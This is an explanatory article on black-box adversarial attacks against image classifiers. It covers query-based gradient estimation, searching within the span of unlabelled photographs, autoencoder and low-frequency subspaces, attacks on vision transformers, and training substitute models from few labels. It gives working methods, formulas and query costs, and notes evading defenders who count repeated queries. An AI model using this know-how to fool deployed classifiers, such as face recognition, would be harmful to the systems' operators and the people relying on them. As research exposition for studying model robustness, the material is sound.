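# Black-box attacks on image classifiers that use unlabelled images

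## What a black-box attack is and what it costs

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "tabby cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the picture so that the classifier returns the wrong label, although a person would still recognise what it shows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known example, in which a network correctly recognised a photograph of a panda, then called it a gibbon with high confidence after researchers added a faint pattern of noise.

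Fooling an image classifier is easy for anyone who holds the network's files. Companies rarely release those files, so a more realistic attacker sends images to the classifier and reads its answers. Researchers call this a black-box attack. The classifier under attack is the target model, and a query is one image sent to it together with the answer received. Queries take time and money, and early attacks needed thousands or millions of them to change one image's label. Using unlabelled images is one way to reduce that number. An attacker can collect these photographs, called auxiliary images, before the attack starts, and nobody has to label them.

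### The classifier and the perturbation

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph at the common size of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. In the file each runs from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255, so that each runs from 0 to 1. The classifier F turns the image x into one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score:

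label(x) = argmaxᵢ F(x)ᵢ

The attacker adds an adversarial perturbation δ, another list of 150,528 numbers, to make the classifier give x + δ a different label. Without a limit on δ the task is trivial, since the attacker could substitute a different photograph. The perturbation limit, ε, is the maximum size of δ in a stated norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an L-infinity limit lets every value in the image change by up to ε. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 limit therefore restricts the combined change, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread over all of them. Limits in the two norms are not interchangeable. For example, shifting every value of a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of about 38.8.

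Values of ε that all look small can also allow very different amounts of change. On the 0-to-1 scale, ε = 0.1 lets each colour value move by 25.5 grey levels out of 255, whereas ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) allows 8. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) uses 0.1 and 0.08. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, but 0.3, or 76.5 levels, on the handwritten digits of MNIST. It also points out that a limit above 0.5 is meaningless, because an attacker could then turn any picture uniformly grey and no classifier could tell what it had shown.

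### What the attacker knows and wants

| Setting | What the attacker has |
|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture and weights, and so exact gradients |
| Soft-label | Queries that return a score for every class |
| Top-k | Queries that return scores for a few leading classes |
| Hard-label | Queries that return only the winning class |
| No-box | No queries at all while making the adversarial image |

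Commercial services tend to sit in the middle rows. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. Google Cloud Vision returned confidence scores for some leading classes, and those scores did not sum to one, while Google Photos attached labels with no scores. The term "no-box" comes from *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which reserved it for an attacker who has some images and class labels but cannot query the target.

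Existing attacks do not always manage to use extra information from the target, though it should make them more efficient. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) adapted a strong soft-label attack to a target that returns only the top class and its score. With 100,000 queries allowed per image, it mostly did worse than a hard-label attack, which ignores the score.

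The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's goal as well as their access. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack achieves its goal. A 90% targeted rate is a much stronger result than a 90% untargeted one, so the two should be reported in separate columns.

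### Estimating the gradient from queries

Suppose the target returns scores. The attacker can then compute a single number for how far an image is from misclassification. For untargeted attacks Chen and colleagues use, apart from a floor on its value,

f(x) = log(score of the true class) − log(highest score among the other classes)

which is positive while the classifier is right and negative once it is wrong. The attacker wants to push f down. The gradient of f lists, for each of the 150,528 values, how fast f changes when that value changes, so it gives a direction in which to push every pixel. With the weights in hand, one backward pass through the network (backpropagation) produces the whole list. From outside, the attacker has to measure it. The finite-difference estimator nudges one value up by a tiny amount h, queries, nudges it down by h, queries again, and divides:

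ĝᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001.

That is two queries per value, so one gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image takes 301,056 queries. Chen and colleagues calculate 536,406 for a 299 by 299 image. Each step of an attack needs one gradient, so an attack of 40 steps would need about 12 million queries for a single picture. Ilyas and colleagues quote a price of 2.40 dollars per 1,000 queries at one commercial service in 2018, after a free allowance of 2,500 queries. At that rate, one gradient costs roughly 720 dollars.

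So practical attacks cut corners. Chen and colleagues update 128 values at a time instead of all of them, and search over a small noise image of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers which they then enlarge to full size. Ilyas and colleagues abandon single pixels and probe along random directions. They draw n noise images u, query the picture with a little of each added and then subtracted, and average:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ ( P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ) · uᵢ

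P is the score of the class the attacker wants, and σ sets the amount of noise. The estimate is roughly the true gradient's projection onto the sampled directions, so it misses any part of the gradient perpendicular to all of them. Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, skip the full gradient estimate. They pick a random direction from a fixed set of mutually perpendicular ones and use the target model's scores to decide whether to add it to the image or subtract it. In all of these methods, the number of queries depends heavily on which directions the attacker tries, and the *Spanning Attack* (2020) uses unlabelled images to choose them.

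The estimator fails when the classifier returns only hard labels, because a nudge of 0.0001 almost never changes the winning class and the difference between the two queries is almost always zero. Ilyas and colleagues instead query many noisy copies of each candidate image and average how highly the wanted class ranks among the returned labels. This average substitutes for the missing score but requires many more queries. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of 1,000 everyday categories, their targeted attacks at ε = 0.05 took a median of 11,550 queries with full scores, 49,624 with only the top class and its score, and 2.7 million with only the top label. At the price above, 2.7 million queries cost about 6,500 dollars per image.

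Those numbers are from 2018 and are not a good guide to how many queries attacks need today. Suya and colleagues report that many untargeted attacks now succeed in under 100 queries when the attacker sees full scores. For hard labels, *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024) covers budgets as small as 100 and 250 queries and reports about five times the success rate of the benchmark attacks, though the resulting rate may still be low. How much any method reduces the number of queries depends on what it is compared with, and researchers disagree about how to count them.

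### Attacking a substitute model

The other basic strategy is to get the gradient from a different model. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model (many papers say "surrogate"), uses full white-box access to it to make an adversarial image, and sends that image to the target. This relies on transfer, which means that an adversarial image made on one model often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, note that transfer fails particularly in targeted attacks.

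Any white-box method works for the local part. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD). The L-infinity version by Mądry and colleagues goes as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus random noise that stays within the limit ε.
2. Run the image through the model and compute the loss L, which is large when the model gives the true class y a low score. Backpropagate to get the gradient of L with respect to every value in the image.
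3. Discard the size of each gradient entry and keep its sign. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project: if a value has strayed further than ε from the original, put it back at the edge of the allowed range. Clip anything that is no longer a valid pixel value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇L(xₜ, y) )

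On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues train with seven steps of 2 grey levels under a limit of 8. Take a colour value of 100, which may end up anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, it goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection pulls back to 108. For a targeted attack the sign flips, and each step lowers the loss for the chosen class. (The name says "descent" although the untargeted version climbs. It descends on the negative loss.)

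PGD is dependable on the model it runs on. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found the final losses tightly bunched, with no outliers, so trying more starting points gains little. But an attacker who runs PGD on a substitute finds the worst image for the substitute rather than for the target. Mądry and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD, and it classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself lowered its accuracy to 50.0%. Images made by the same attack on an independently trained copy lowered it only to 64.2%, and images made on a copy with ordinary training lowered it to 86.0%. Two substitutes with the same architecture can therefore differ greatly in usefulness, although these figures come from a hardened target and are little guide to how an undefended classifier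 would fare.

PGD steps on a substitute require no queries to the target. If the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers, the queries go into labelling the training images, and afterwards the attacker can try any number of pictures on the substitute without further queries. This also looks less suspicious, because a defender can catch many query attacks by counting repeated requests for the same input, as Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) observe in *SemiAdv*. They query each image only once and read only the label, then run a variant of PGD on the substitute.

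### How close a copy the substitute is

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two standards for a copied model. Accuracy is the share of images it labels correctly. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the target, right or wrong:

fidelity = Pr( label from substitute = label from target ), for images x drawn from D

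A copy with high fidelity repeats the target's mistakes. The formula gives fidelity in the usual sense when D consists of ordinary test images, and adversarial fidelity when D consists of adversarial images. Adversarial fidelity is closer to what an attacker needs.

A substitute can agree with its target much more often on test images than on adversarial ones. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They knew the details of the target's training setup, and only the random choices in training differed, which is more favourable than any real attacker could expect. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of test images and 67.1% of adversarial ones. The adversarial images were made on the target, at a limit of 25 grey levels, whereas an attacker makes them on the substitute, so 67.1% is not a transfer rate. Still, agreement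 is easier to achieve on test images, so reporting only that figure leaves out the harder case.

### What unlabelled images can supply

Unlabelled photographs contain information about which patterns of pixels tend to occur together and which visual features (edges, textures, shapes) distinguish one kind of picture from another. They also give the attacker suitable images to send to the target classifier. Jagielski and colleagues assume the attacker has natural images for their learning-based attack, and they treat the public ImageNet collection as unlabelled data.

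Unlabelled photographs do not include the target's answers. An attacker cannot tell from a picture of a husky whether the target has a class for huskies, or whether it would mistake this one for a wolf. Better images would not provide this information. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, copies trained under near-ideal conditions still disagreed with the target on more than 6% of test images, because some answers depend on chance in training. An attacker has to query the target to learn those answers, or risk that an attack built on another model will not transfer.

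How closely the attacker's images match the target's training data also matters. Suya and colleagues think the most likely attacker has many images that only loosely resemble the target's data, but they found no published attack designed for that case.

Attackers use auxiliary images in three ways. In a query attack, they can use the images to restrict the search to directions in which a perturbation is more likely to work. They can also train a usable substitute for the target by semi-supervised learning, which combines a few images labelled by the target with many unlabelled ones. Or they can learn features from the images alone and use those features to create the adversarial image without querying the target.

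## Narrowing the search with unlabelled images

A query attack on a 224 by 224 photograph draws random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Nearly all of them are close to perpendicular to the gradient, so most queries test directions that barely affect the target's scores. Averaging over 50 random directions recovers about 50/150,528, or 0.03%, of the gradient's squared length. The attack can still work, because many small steps in a very roughly correct direction will move an image across a nearby decision boundary.

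*Spanning Attack* draws the directions from a much smaller set, the weighted sums of the auxiliary images. The rest of the attack stays the same, so the method can be added to almost any attack that draws random directions (the host attack).

### Searching inside the span of some photographs

The span of a set of images is everything the attacker can make by multiplying each image by some number, possibly negative, and adding the results. If the set has M images of D values each, and none is a weighted sum of the others, the span has M dimensions out of a possible D.

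1. Before the attack, convert the M images into M directions q₁, …, q_M that have length one, are perpendicular to each other and have the same span. This is an orthonormal basis.
2. Each time the host attack needs a random direction, draw M numbers v₁, …, v_M from a normal distribution and use them as weights on the basis directions.
3. Multiply the result by √(D/M) and give it to the host attack.

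As a formula:

u = √(D/M) · Σ vⱼqⱼ

For a draw from the span, the square root raises the expected squared length from M to D. A list of D independent standard normal numbers has an expected squared length of D, and the host attack's step sizes are set for directions of about that length.

Take an image with four values, so D = 4, and M = 2 auxiliary images, a₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0) and a₂ = (1, 1, 1, 1). Dividing a₁ by its length gives q₁ = (1, 1, 0, 0)/√2. Subtracting from a₂ the part that lies along q₁ leaves (0, 0, 1, 1), and dividing that by its length gives q₂ = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2. (This is the Gram-Schmidt procedure.) If the random weights come out as 1 and −0.5, then

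u = √2 · (q₁ − 0.5q₂) = (1, 1, −0.5, −0.5)

In every direction the attack can now draw, the first two values move together and so do the last two.

Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1, −2, 0). The closest vector in the span is (2, 2, −1, −1), which averages the gradient within each pair. Its squared length is 10, compared with 14 for the gradient, so the attacker keeps 71% of the squared length and measures two unknowns instead of four. If the gradient were (1, −1, 1, −1), the method would fail completely, because the gradient's projection onto the span would be zero and small steps within the span would hardly change the score.

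The benefit of searching only the span depends on p, the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in it. With n random directions, and n well below M, an attack recovers roughly n/D of the squared length when it searches the full space and p·n/M when it searches the span. The span is therefore better if p is greater than M/D. That threshold is 50% in the small example and only 0.66% for 1,000 photographs of 150,528 values. A random subspace of 1,000 dimensions also contains 0.66% of the squared length on average, so searching one should bring no benefit.

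Storage isn't much of an obstacle with 1,000 vectors, which take 0.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The attacker computes them once, offline, and can reuse them for every picture. Guo and colleagues ruled out Gram-Schmidt bases for their own attack on ImageNet because memory use grows with the number of vectors. A complete basis would take about 91 gigabytes.

### The theorems and their limits

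*Spanning Attack* may help explain why photographs would do better than chance. It proves that, for two simple kinds of classifier, the smallest perturbation (in the L2 norm) that changes the label lies in the span of the classifier's training images.

A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images and gives a new picture the label of the closest one. Let a and b be two training images. The perturbed picture x + δ is at least as close to a as to b when

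‖x + δ − a‖² ≤ ‖x + δ − b‖²

Expanding both sides cancels the term ‖x + δ‖² and leaves

2(x + δ)·(a − b) ≥ ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

So the perturbation affects the outcome only through its dot products with training images. We can split δ into a part inside the span of those images and a part perpendicular to all of them. The perpendicular part has a dot product of zero with every training image, so removing it changes none of the comparisons and, by Pythagoras, makes δ shorter. The shortest successful perturbation therefore has no perpendicular part.

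The other classifier is a linear support vector machine, which computes w·x + b and chooses between two classes by the sign. Training produces a w that is a weighted sum of training images. The shortest route to the decision boundary runs straight along w:

δ = −(w·x + b) · w / ‖w‖²

This is a multiple of w and so lies in the span. (To change the label, the picture has to go a hair past the boundary.)

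These proofs are correct but of little use to the attacker. They do not cover neural networks, and *Spanning Attack* leaves that case as an open problem. They also concern the target's own training images, which the attacker does not have, rather than photographs from elsewhere.

Even for the simple classifiers, the theorem may not narrow the search, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, each with 150,528 values at the usual size, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000, each with 3,072 values. When images outnumber values this heavily, their span can easily be the entire space, and then the theorem doesn't rule out any perturbation. The theorem can also fail under an L-infinity limit, since removing the perpendicular part shortens δ in the L2 norm but may increase its largest single value.

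### Results on ImageNet

*Spanning Attack* uses 1,000 auxiliary images from ImageNet's validation set and allows 10,000 queries per attacked image. The targets are ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. The L2 limit on the perturbation is 12.27, which would be reached by changing every pixel value by about 8 levels out of 255.

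Two of the host attacks use the target's scores. RGF (random gradient-free) averages score differences along random directions, much like the estimator described earlier, and SPSA is similar. The other two use only the top label. The Boundary attack starts from an image that the target already misclassifies and takes random steps towards the original, keeping only those after which the image is still misclassified. Sign-OPT searches for the direction with the nearest decision boundary. It measures the distance along one direction by binary search, then tests a slightly different direction with a single query at the same distance. If the target still gives the true label there, the boundary is further away in the new direction.

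The results on ResNet-50 were:

| Host attack | Success rate, alone | Success rate, with span | Mean queries, alone | Mean queries, with span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGF | 97.1% | 99.1% | 590 | 330 |
| SPSA | 97.2% | 99.1% | 585 | 331 |
| Boundary | 72% | 88% | 4,134 | 3,198 |
| Sign-OPT | 97% | 100% | 2,392 | 1,053 |

The mean number of queries fell by 14% to 58% across all twelve pairs of host and target. On every target, the reduction was largest for Sign-OPT and smallest for the Boundary attack, although the Boundary attack had the largest rise in success rate, from 67% to 89% on DenseNet-121. No success rate fell. *Spanning Attack* also tested other L2 limits, using RGF on ResNet-50, and the improvement held.

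Cutting the number of queries by about half is useful, but it is far less than the reduction in dimensions might suggest. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) cites a standard convergence rate for optimisation that uses only queries. After T steps in d dimensions, the error shrinks like √(d/T), so the number of steps needed to reach a given error is proportional to d. Going from 150,528 dimensions to 1,000 would therefore cut the number of steps by a factor of about 150, rather than the observed two, if the smaller space were just as good to search. However, the rate only describes progress towards the best point in the space being searched, and the span leaves out most of the original space, probably including much of the gradient.

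### Which photographs, and how many

The controls are more informative than the main result. All of them use RGF against ResNet-50.

| Source of the search directions | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full space (RGF alone) | 97.1% | 590 | 358 |
| ImageNet images, all classes | 99.1% | 330 | 205 |
| ImageNet images, 50 of the 1,000 classes | 99.1% | 317 | 205 |
| Flickr8k photographs | 99.0% | 318 | 205 |
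| Random noise images | 96.0% | 654 | 358 |

Random noise gave slightly worse results than no restriction, as expected from the M/D threshold. A direction drawn from a random subspace is no better than one drawn from the full space, and the attack cannot leave that subspace if it proves unhelpful. So low dimension alone does not explain the saving, and the content of the photographs matters.

The choice of photographs seems to matter much less. Images from only 50 classes worked as well as images from all 1,000, and so did Flickr8k, a collection of captioned photographs not used to train the target. This is encouraging for an attacker whose images only loosely match the target's training data, which Suya and colleagues consider the most likely situation. However, Flickr8k and ImageNet both consist largely of everyday photographs from the web. *Spanning Attack* suggests that someone attacking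 a face recognition system could collect faces from the web, but it tests only general object recognition. Attacking a classifier for X-rays or satellite images would be a harder test of whether any photographs will work.

About 400 images were enough to beat RGF alone. The experiments used 100 to 1,000 images, and results improved as the number of images grew throughout that range. This can't continue indefinitely, because 150,528 linearly independent images span the full input space, so the method no longer narrows the search and becomes the same as the attack it was added to. The best number of images is unknown.

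The Flickr8k result also weakens the theorems as an explanation. If the advantage came from using the target's training images, unrelated photographs should have done worse, but they did not. The advantage more likely comes from something nearly all photographs share, such as neighbouring pixels having similar values. Weighted sums of photographs keep some of that smoothness, which random noise lacks. The controls do not include a smooth basis, also with 1,000 dimensions, built without photographs, which would have tested this directly.

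### Common and rare patterns within the span

The attacker can narrow the search further by ranking the directions inside the span. A singular value decomposition of the collected images gives perpendicular directions, each a pattern of pixels, ordered by how strongly they are present in the images. The top directions, such as broad areas of light and dark, account for much of the images' content, while the bottom ones contribute little to any image.

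With 1,000 images, *Spanning Attack* compared the top 800 directions with the bottom 800. The attack needed a mean of 299 queries and a median of 154 with the bottom 800, compared with 354 and 205 with the top 800. The success rate was 99.1% in both cases. With all 1,000 directions, the mean was 330 and the median was 205.

The medians make this difference look larger than it is. Every RGF median in these experiments is one more than a multiple of 51, which suggests that the attack uses 51 queries per step. If so, the medians of 205 and 154 queries correspond to four and three steps, and the unrestricted attack's 358 to seven. The means, which are a finer measure, differ by 16%. The two sets also share 600 of their 800 directions, so the difference comes entirely from the 200 directions at each end.

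*Spanning Attack* interprets the result geometrically. Natural images occupy a thin, curved region of the space of all possible images (the data manifold), and adversarial perturbations are more likely to point out of this region than along it. That would fit the better performance of the bottom directions. The result also suggests that smoothness isn't all that matters, since the top directions are probably the smoothest and dropping 200 of them helped. The best directions may be ones that are rare in photographs but still resemble them more than random noise does. But the comparison covers only one host attack on one network, which is weak evidence for a claim about geometry.

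### Learning a subspace with an autoencoder

The span is a linear construction, limited to sums of the collected images. Tu and colleagues had already tried a more flexible way of using unlabelled images. They train an autoencoder, which is a pair of networks: an encoder that compresses an image to a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. Training minimises the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, so it needs no labels and no queries. The attacker then searches for a short code δ′ and adds the decoder's output to the picture:

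x = x₀ + Decoder(δ′)

On ImageNet, the code had about 3,000 numbers, compared with 268,000 in the image. Tu and colleagues chose an autoencoder because earlier work had found that successful perturbations can faintly resemble the attacker's target class. A decoder trained to reconstruct images might produce such patterns more readily than raw noise would.

As a control, they replaced the decoder with bilinear resizing, the ordinary method of enlarging a small picture by blending neighbouring pixels, which needs no auxiliary images at all. They also ran the older ZOO attack of Chen and colleagues, which estimates the gradient value by value, with each way of enlarging. That gives four combinations. For targeted attacks on 50 ImageNet images, the mean number of queries to the first success, with the success rate in brackets, was:

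| How the attack estimates the gradient | Bilinear resizing | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Value by value (ZOO) | 2,226,405 (76%) | 1,588,920 (92%) |
| Along random directions (AutoZOOM) | 14,229 (100%) | 13,525 (100%) |

The headline claim is a 99.39% reduction in queries from the top left cell of the table to the bottom right. Almost all of it comes from moving down the table, because ZOO uses 256 queries on each step, whereas AutoZOOM uses two until it first succeeds. Moving across the bottom row, which adds the unlabelled images, saves 5%. When Tu and colleagues counted queries until the perturbation was also below a fixed size, the gap shrank to 1% (14,915 queries against 15,064).

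The autoencoder did better on small images. On CIFAR-10 it cut the mean number of queries from 624 to 259 at the most favourable setting, and on MNIST from 612 to 510. Tu and colleagues still recommend the bilinear version as the practical choice for testing a model, because it needs no training and the autoencoder's gain is sometimes marginal.

Searching fewer dimensions helped the attack a great deal, whichever way the attacker reduced them. Without any reduction, the same attack on ImageNet could not succeed within 200,000 queries. *AutoZOOM* is therefore strong evidence for searching a small space, but at ImageNet size it is only weak evidence for using unlabelled images to choose that space.

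### Directions taken from other models

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, take their search directions from classifiers instead of photographs. The attacker trains a few reference models, computes each one's gradient with respect to the picture under attack, and searches only within the span of those gradients. If the reference models are sensitive to roughly the same changes as the target, a few directions can contain more of the target's gradient than 1,000 photographs do. However, the gradients from a few models may miss something the target relies on. Yan and colleagues partly address this by randomly switching off units or layers in the reference models (dropout), which varies the gradients. They report large improvements over earlier attacks in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even when the reference models are trained on a small dataset that shares no images with the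 target's training data.

According to *Spanning Attack*, the gradient method needs 75,000 labelled images, while the paper's own method needs 1,000 unlabelled ones. In the paper's tests with only 1,000 labelled images, the gradient method succeeded on 58.7% of attacked images on ResNet-50, with a mean of 641 queries, which is much worse than RGF with no auxiliary data. Success rates were similar on VGG-16 (68.6%) and DenseNet-121 (59%).

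This comparison is unfair to the gradient method, and *Spanning Attack* presents it only as an adaptation for completeness. Yan and colleagues designed their attack for L-infinity limits and far more data, and reference models trained on 1,000 images are bound to be poor. The result still shows that the gradient method can't replace the span when labels are scarce. An attacker with plenty of labels, or with classifiers already trained by someone else on similar images, may well do better with gradients.

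### Subspaces that need no images

If smoothness accounts for most of the benefit, the attacker could use a standard smooth basis instead of collecting photographs. One option is the discrete cosine transform (DCT), used in JPEG compression, which represents an image as a sum of cosine waves. Low frequencies are gradual changes across the image, and high frequencies are fine detail. Guo and colleagues tested two versions of their attack on ImageNet. One changed single pixel values, and the other added low-frequency waves, starting with the lowest eighth of all frequencies and including more when those ran out.

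Against ResNet-50, 98% of the low-frequency directions they sampled lowered the score of the true class when they either added or subtracted the wave. For single pixel values the figure was 73%. The mean for untargeted attacks fell from 1,665 queries to 1,283 and the median from 944 to 582. (These counts are not comparable with those for RGF above, because the perturbations were much smaller, with average L2 norms of 3 to 4 instead of a limit of 12.27.)

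The low-frequency version was less reliable in targeted attacks. Its median was lower, at 4,854 queries against 7,038 for the pixel version, but it failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version eventually succeeded on all of them. Some images evidently have no suitable low-frequency perturbation, or none that the attack can reach. The same can happen with any subspace, including the span of a set of photographs, although searching that span raised success rates under a budget of 10,000 queries. CIFAR-10 images have only 3,072 values, which leaves much less room to save queries, and there the low-frequency version averaged 353 queries against 322 for the pixel version.

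A small search space also makes some methods practical. Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021), in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, use Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of all the answers so far and uses it to choose the most promising next query. This method needs few queries but is impractical in 150,000 or more dimensions, so they search over low-frequency waves, or over a small noise image that they enlarge by repeating each value. In one ImageNet example they search over 972 numbers, close to the dimension of the span of 1,000 photographs. With at most 1,000 queries and only the winning label, they report success rates two to ten times those of earlier attacks. Part of that improvement comes from the optimiser, so it doesn't measure the effect of the smaller space alone. The attack does show that an attacker can succeed with few queries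 and no auxiliary images.

### Vision transformers

The experiments above with spans, autoencoders and low frequencies mostly target convolutional networks. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches. Search directions that work well against one architecture may not work well against the other.

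Zhou, Shi and Wang (2024), in *Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers*, tested this with a fixed basis. Their attack, AdvViT, applies the DCT separately to every 16 by 16 patch and perturbs only the nine lowest of the 256 frequencies in each colour channel. For a 224 by 224 picture, that leaves 5,292 numbers to search. AdvViT also puts more of the perturbation into detailed patches, where people are less likely to notice it. A stronger version, AdvViT+, uses an improved Sign-OPT, called Sign-OPT+, as its host. Zhou and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet images per target and counted an attack as successful if the L2 norm of the perturbation was below 5.

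| Target | Sign-OPT+ alone | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 67% | 58% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 82% | 75% |
| DeiT-T (transformer) | 68% | 84% |
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 45% | 72% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 46% | 60% |
| Swin-T (transformer) | 53% | 70% |
| Swin-S (transformer) | 34% | 34% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 31% | 50% |

The patch basis helped against five of the six transformers and hurt against both convolutional networks. Most of the improvement came from restricting the attack to low frequencies. On DeiT-S, an attack using all frequencies succeeded on 13% of images, while one using only low frequencies succeeded on 63%. Adding the weighting by detail raised this to 72%.

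Zhou and colleagues argue that the attack works best when its patches are the same size as the model's. On DeiT-T, which uses 16 by 16 patches, the average perturbation had an L2 norm of 3.18 with 16 by 16 patches, 3.65 with 8 by 8 patches and 3.70 with 20 by 20 patches. Matching sizes can't be the whole explanation, because the 16 by 16 basis also helped against two of the three Swin transformers, which start from 4 by 4 patches.

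An attacker who cannot see inside the target has to guess its architecture. On these figures, a wrong guess loses 7 to 9 percentage points if the patch basis is used against a convolutional network, and up to 27 if it is left out against a transformer. Photographs do not require that guess, since their span is the same whatever the target is. But the share of a transformer's gradient that falls inside that span could be larger or smaller than for ResNet-50. *Spanning Attack* reports savings only on convolutional networks, so its results do not show which.

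## Training a substitute model from few labels and many unlabelled images

Narrowing the search reduces the number of queries each attack needs, but the attacker still has to query the target again for every new picture. Someone who wants to alter hundreds of pictures may do better to use queries once to get labels for training a substitute model, then attack the substitute without querying the target further. This is difficult because classifiers usually learn from tens of thousands of labelled images, and each label requires a query.

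### Synthetic training images

The first practical answer was to make up most of the training images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, start from about a hundred images, query the target for their labels and train a first, poor substitute. They then make a new image from each old one:

x_new = x + λ · sign( ∂F_y(x)/∂x )

Here y is the label the target gave to x, F_y is the substitute's score for that label, and λ is a fixed step size, usually 0.1. The step follows a direction in which the substitute's output changes quickly, because the target's labels are most useful for training there. The attacker queries the target with the new images, retrains the substitute on all the labelled images collected so far, and repeats.

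The training set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. To slow this down, Papernot and colleagues let every image produce a new one only for the first σ rounds. After that they pick κ images at random in each round and extend only those. Starting from n images, ρ rounds then cost

n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ)

queries. With n = 100, σ = 3, κ = 400 and ρ = 6, that is 2,000 instead of 6,400.

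The researchers tested the method without the shortcut on MetaMind, an online service that had trained a classifier on MNIST digits for them. They made the adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a single PGD step of size ε with no random start. At ε = 0.3, which allows large perturbations, the target misclassified 84.24% of the images. When the initial set was 100 digits that the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was 78.72%, even though that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary test digits correctly. On a classifier of 43 kinds of traffic sign, which the researchers trained themselves, the rates were between 64% and 69% at the same ε.

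Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as queries, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it. *Spanning Attack* later found that random noise was not useful for search directions either.

Another way to save queries is to be choosy about them. In active learning, the learner picks the examples whose labels would teach it most. Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, generate candidate images with stronger white-box attacks, which carry them across the substitute's decision boundary, and then query only the candidates the substitute is least sure about. One of their measures of uncertainty is the entropy of the substitute's class probabilities:

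H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

An image with class probabilities of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.11, and one with (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.90, so the attacker would query the second image first. The most uncertain images may all be alike, so the attacker also favours candidates that are far from every image already in the training set.

With this diversity rule, the attack on MNIST needed 600 queries to reduce the target's accuracy on adversarial images to 10%. Selection by entropy alone needed over 1,600, and the method of Papernot and colleagues needed over 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the three figures were 400, over 5,000 and over 25,600.

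On CIFAR-10, 400 selected queries did much better than 25,600 unselected ones. When Li and colleagues ran the attack without selection, the target still classified 26% to 38% of the adversarial images correctly after 25,600 queries, depending on how they had made the queries. One possible reason for the difference is that small batches let the attacker retrain the substitute more often, and so make better candidates. They did not separate that effect from the effect of selection.

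It is even possible to begin with no images at all. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into pictures, alongside the substitute. The target labels the pictures and the substitute learns to reproduce the labels, while the generator learns to produce pictures on which the two models disagree. Left to itself, such a generator tends to produce only a few classes. DaST therefore gives it a separate branch for each class, and trains it on the loss

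L = exp(−d) + 0.2 · L_C

where d measures the disagreement between target and substitute. The term L_C is small when the substitute assigns pictures from branch n to class n. Ideally the target would do this checking, but the attacker cannot backpropagate through the target, so the substitute takes its place.

This worked on digits but barely on photographs. With hard labels, the DaST substitute reached 84% accuracy on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. With full scores, it reached 98% and 25%. Training also took a very large number of queries. Zhou and colleagues used 20 million in the hard-label version against a digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure.

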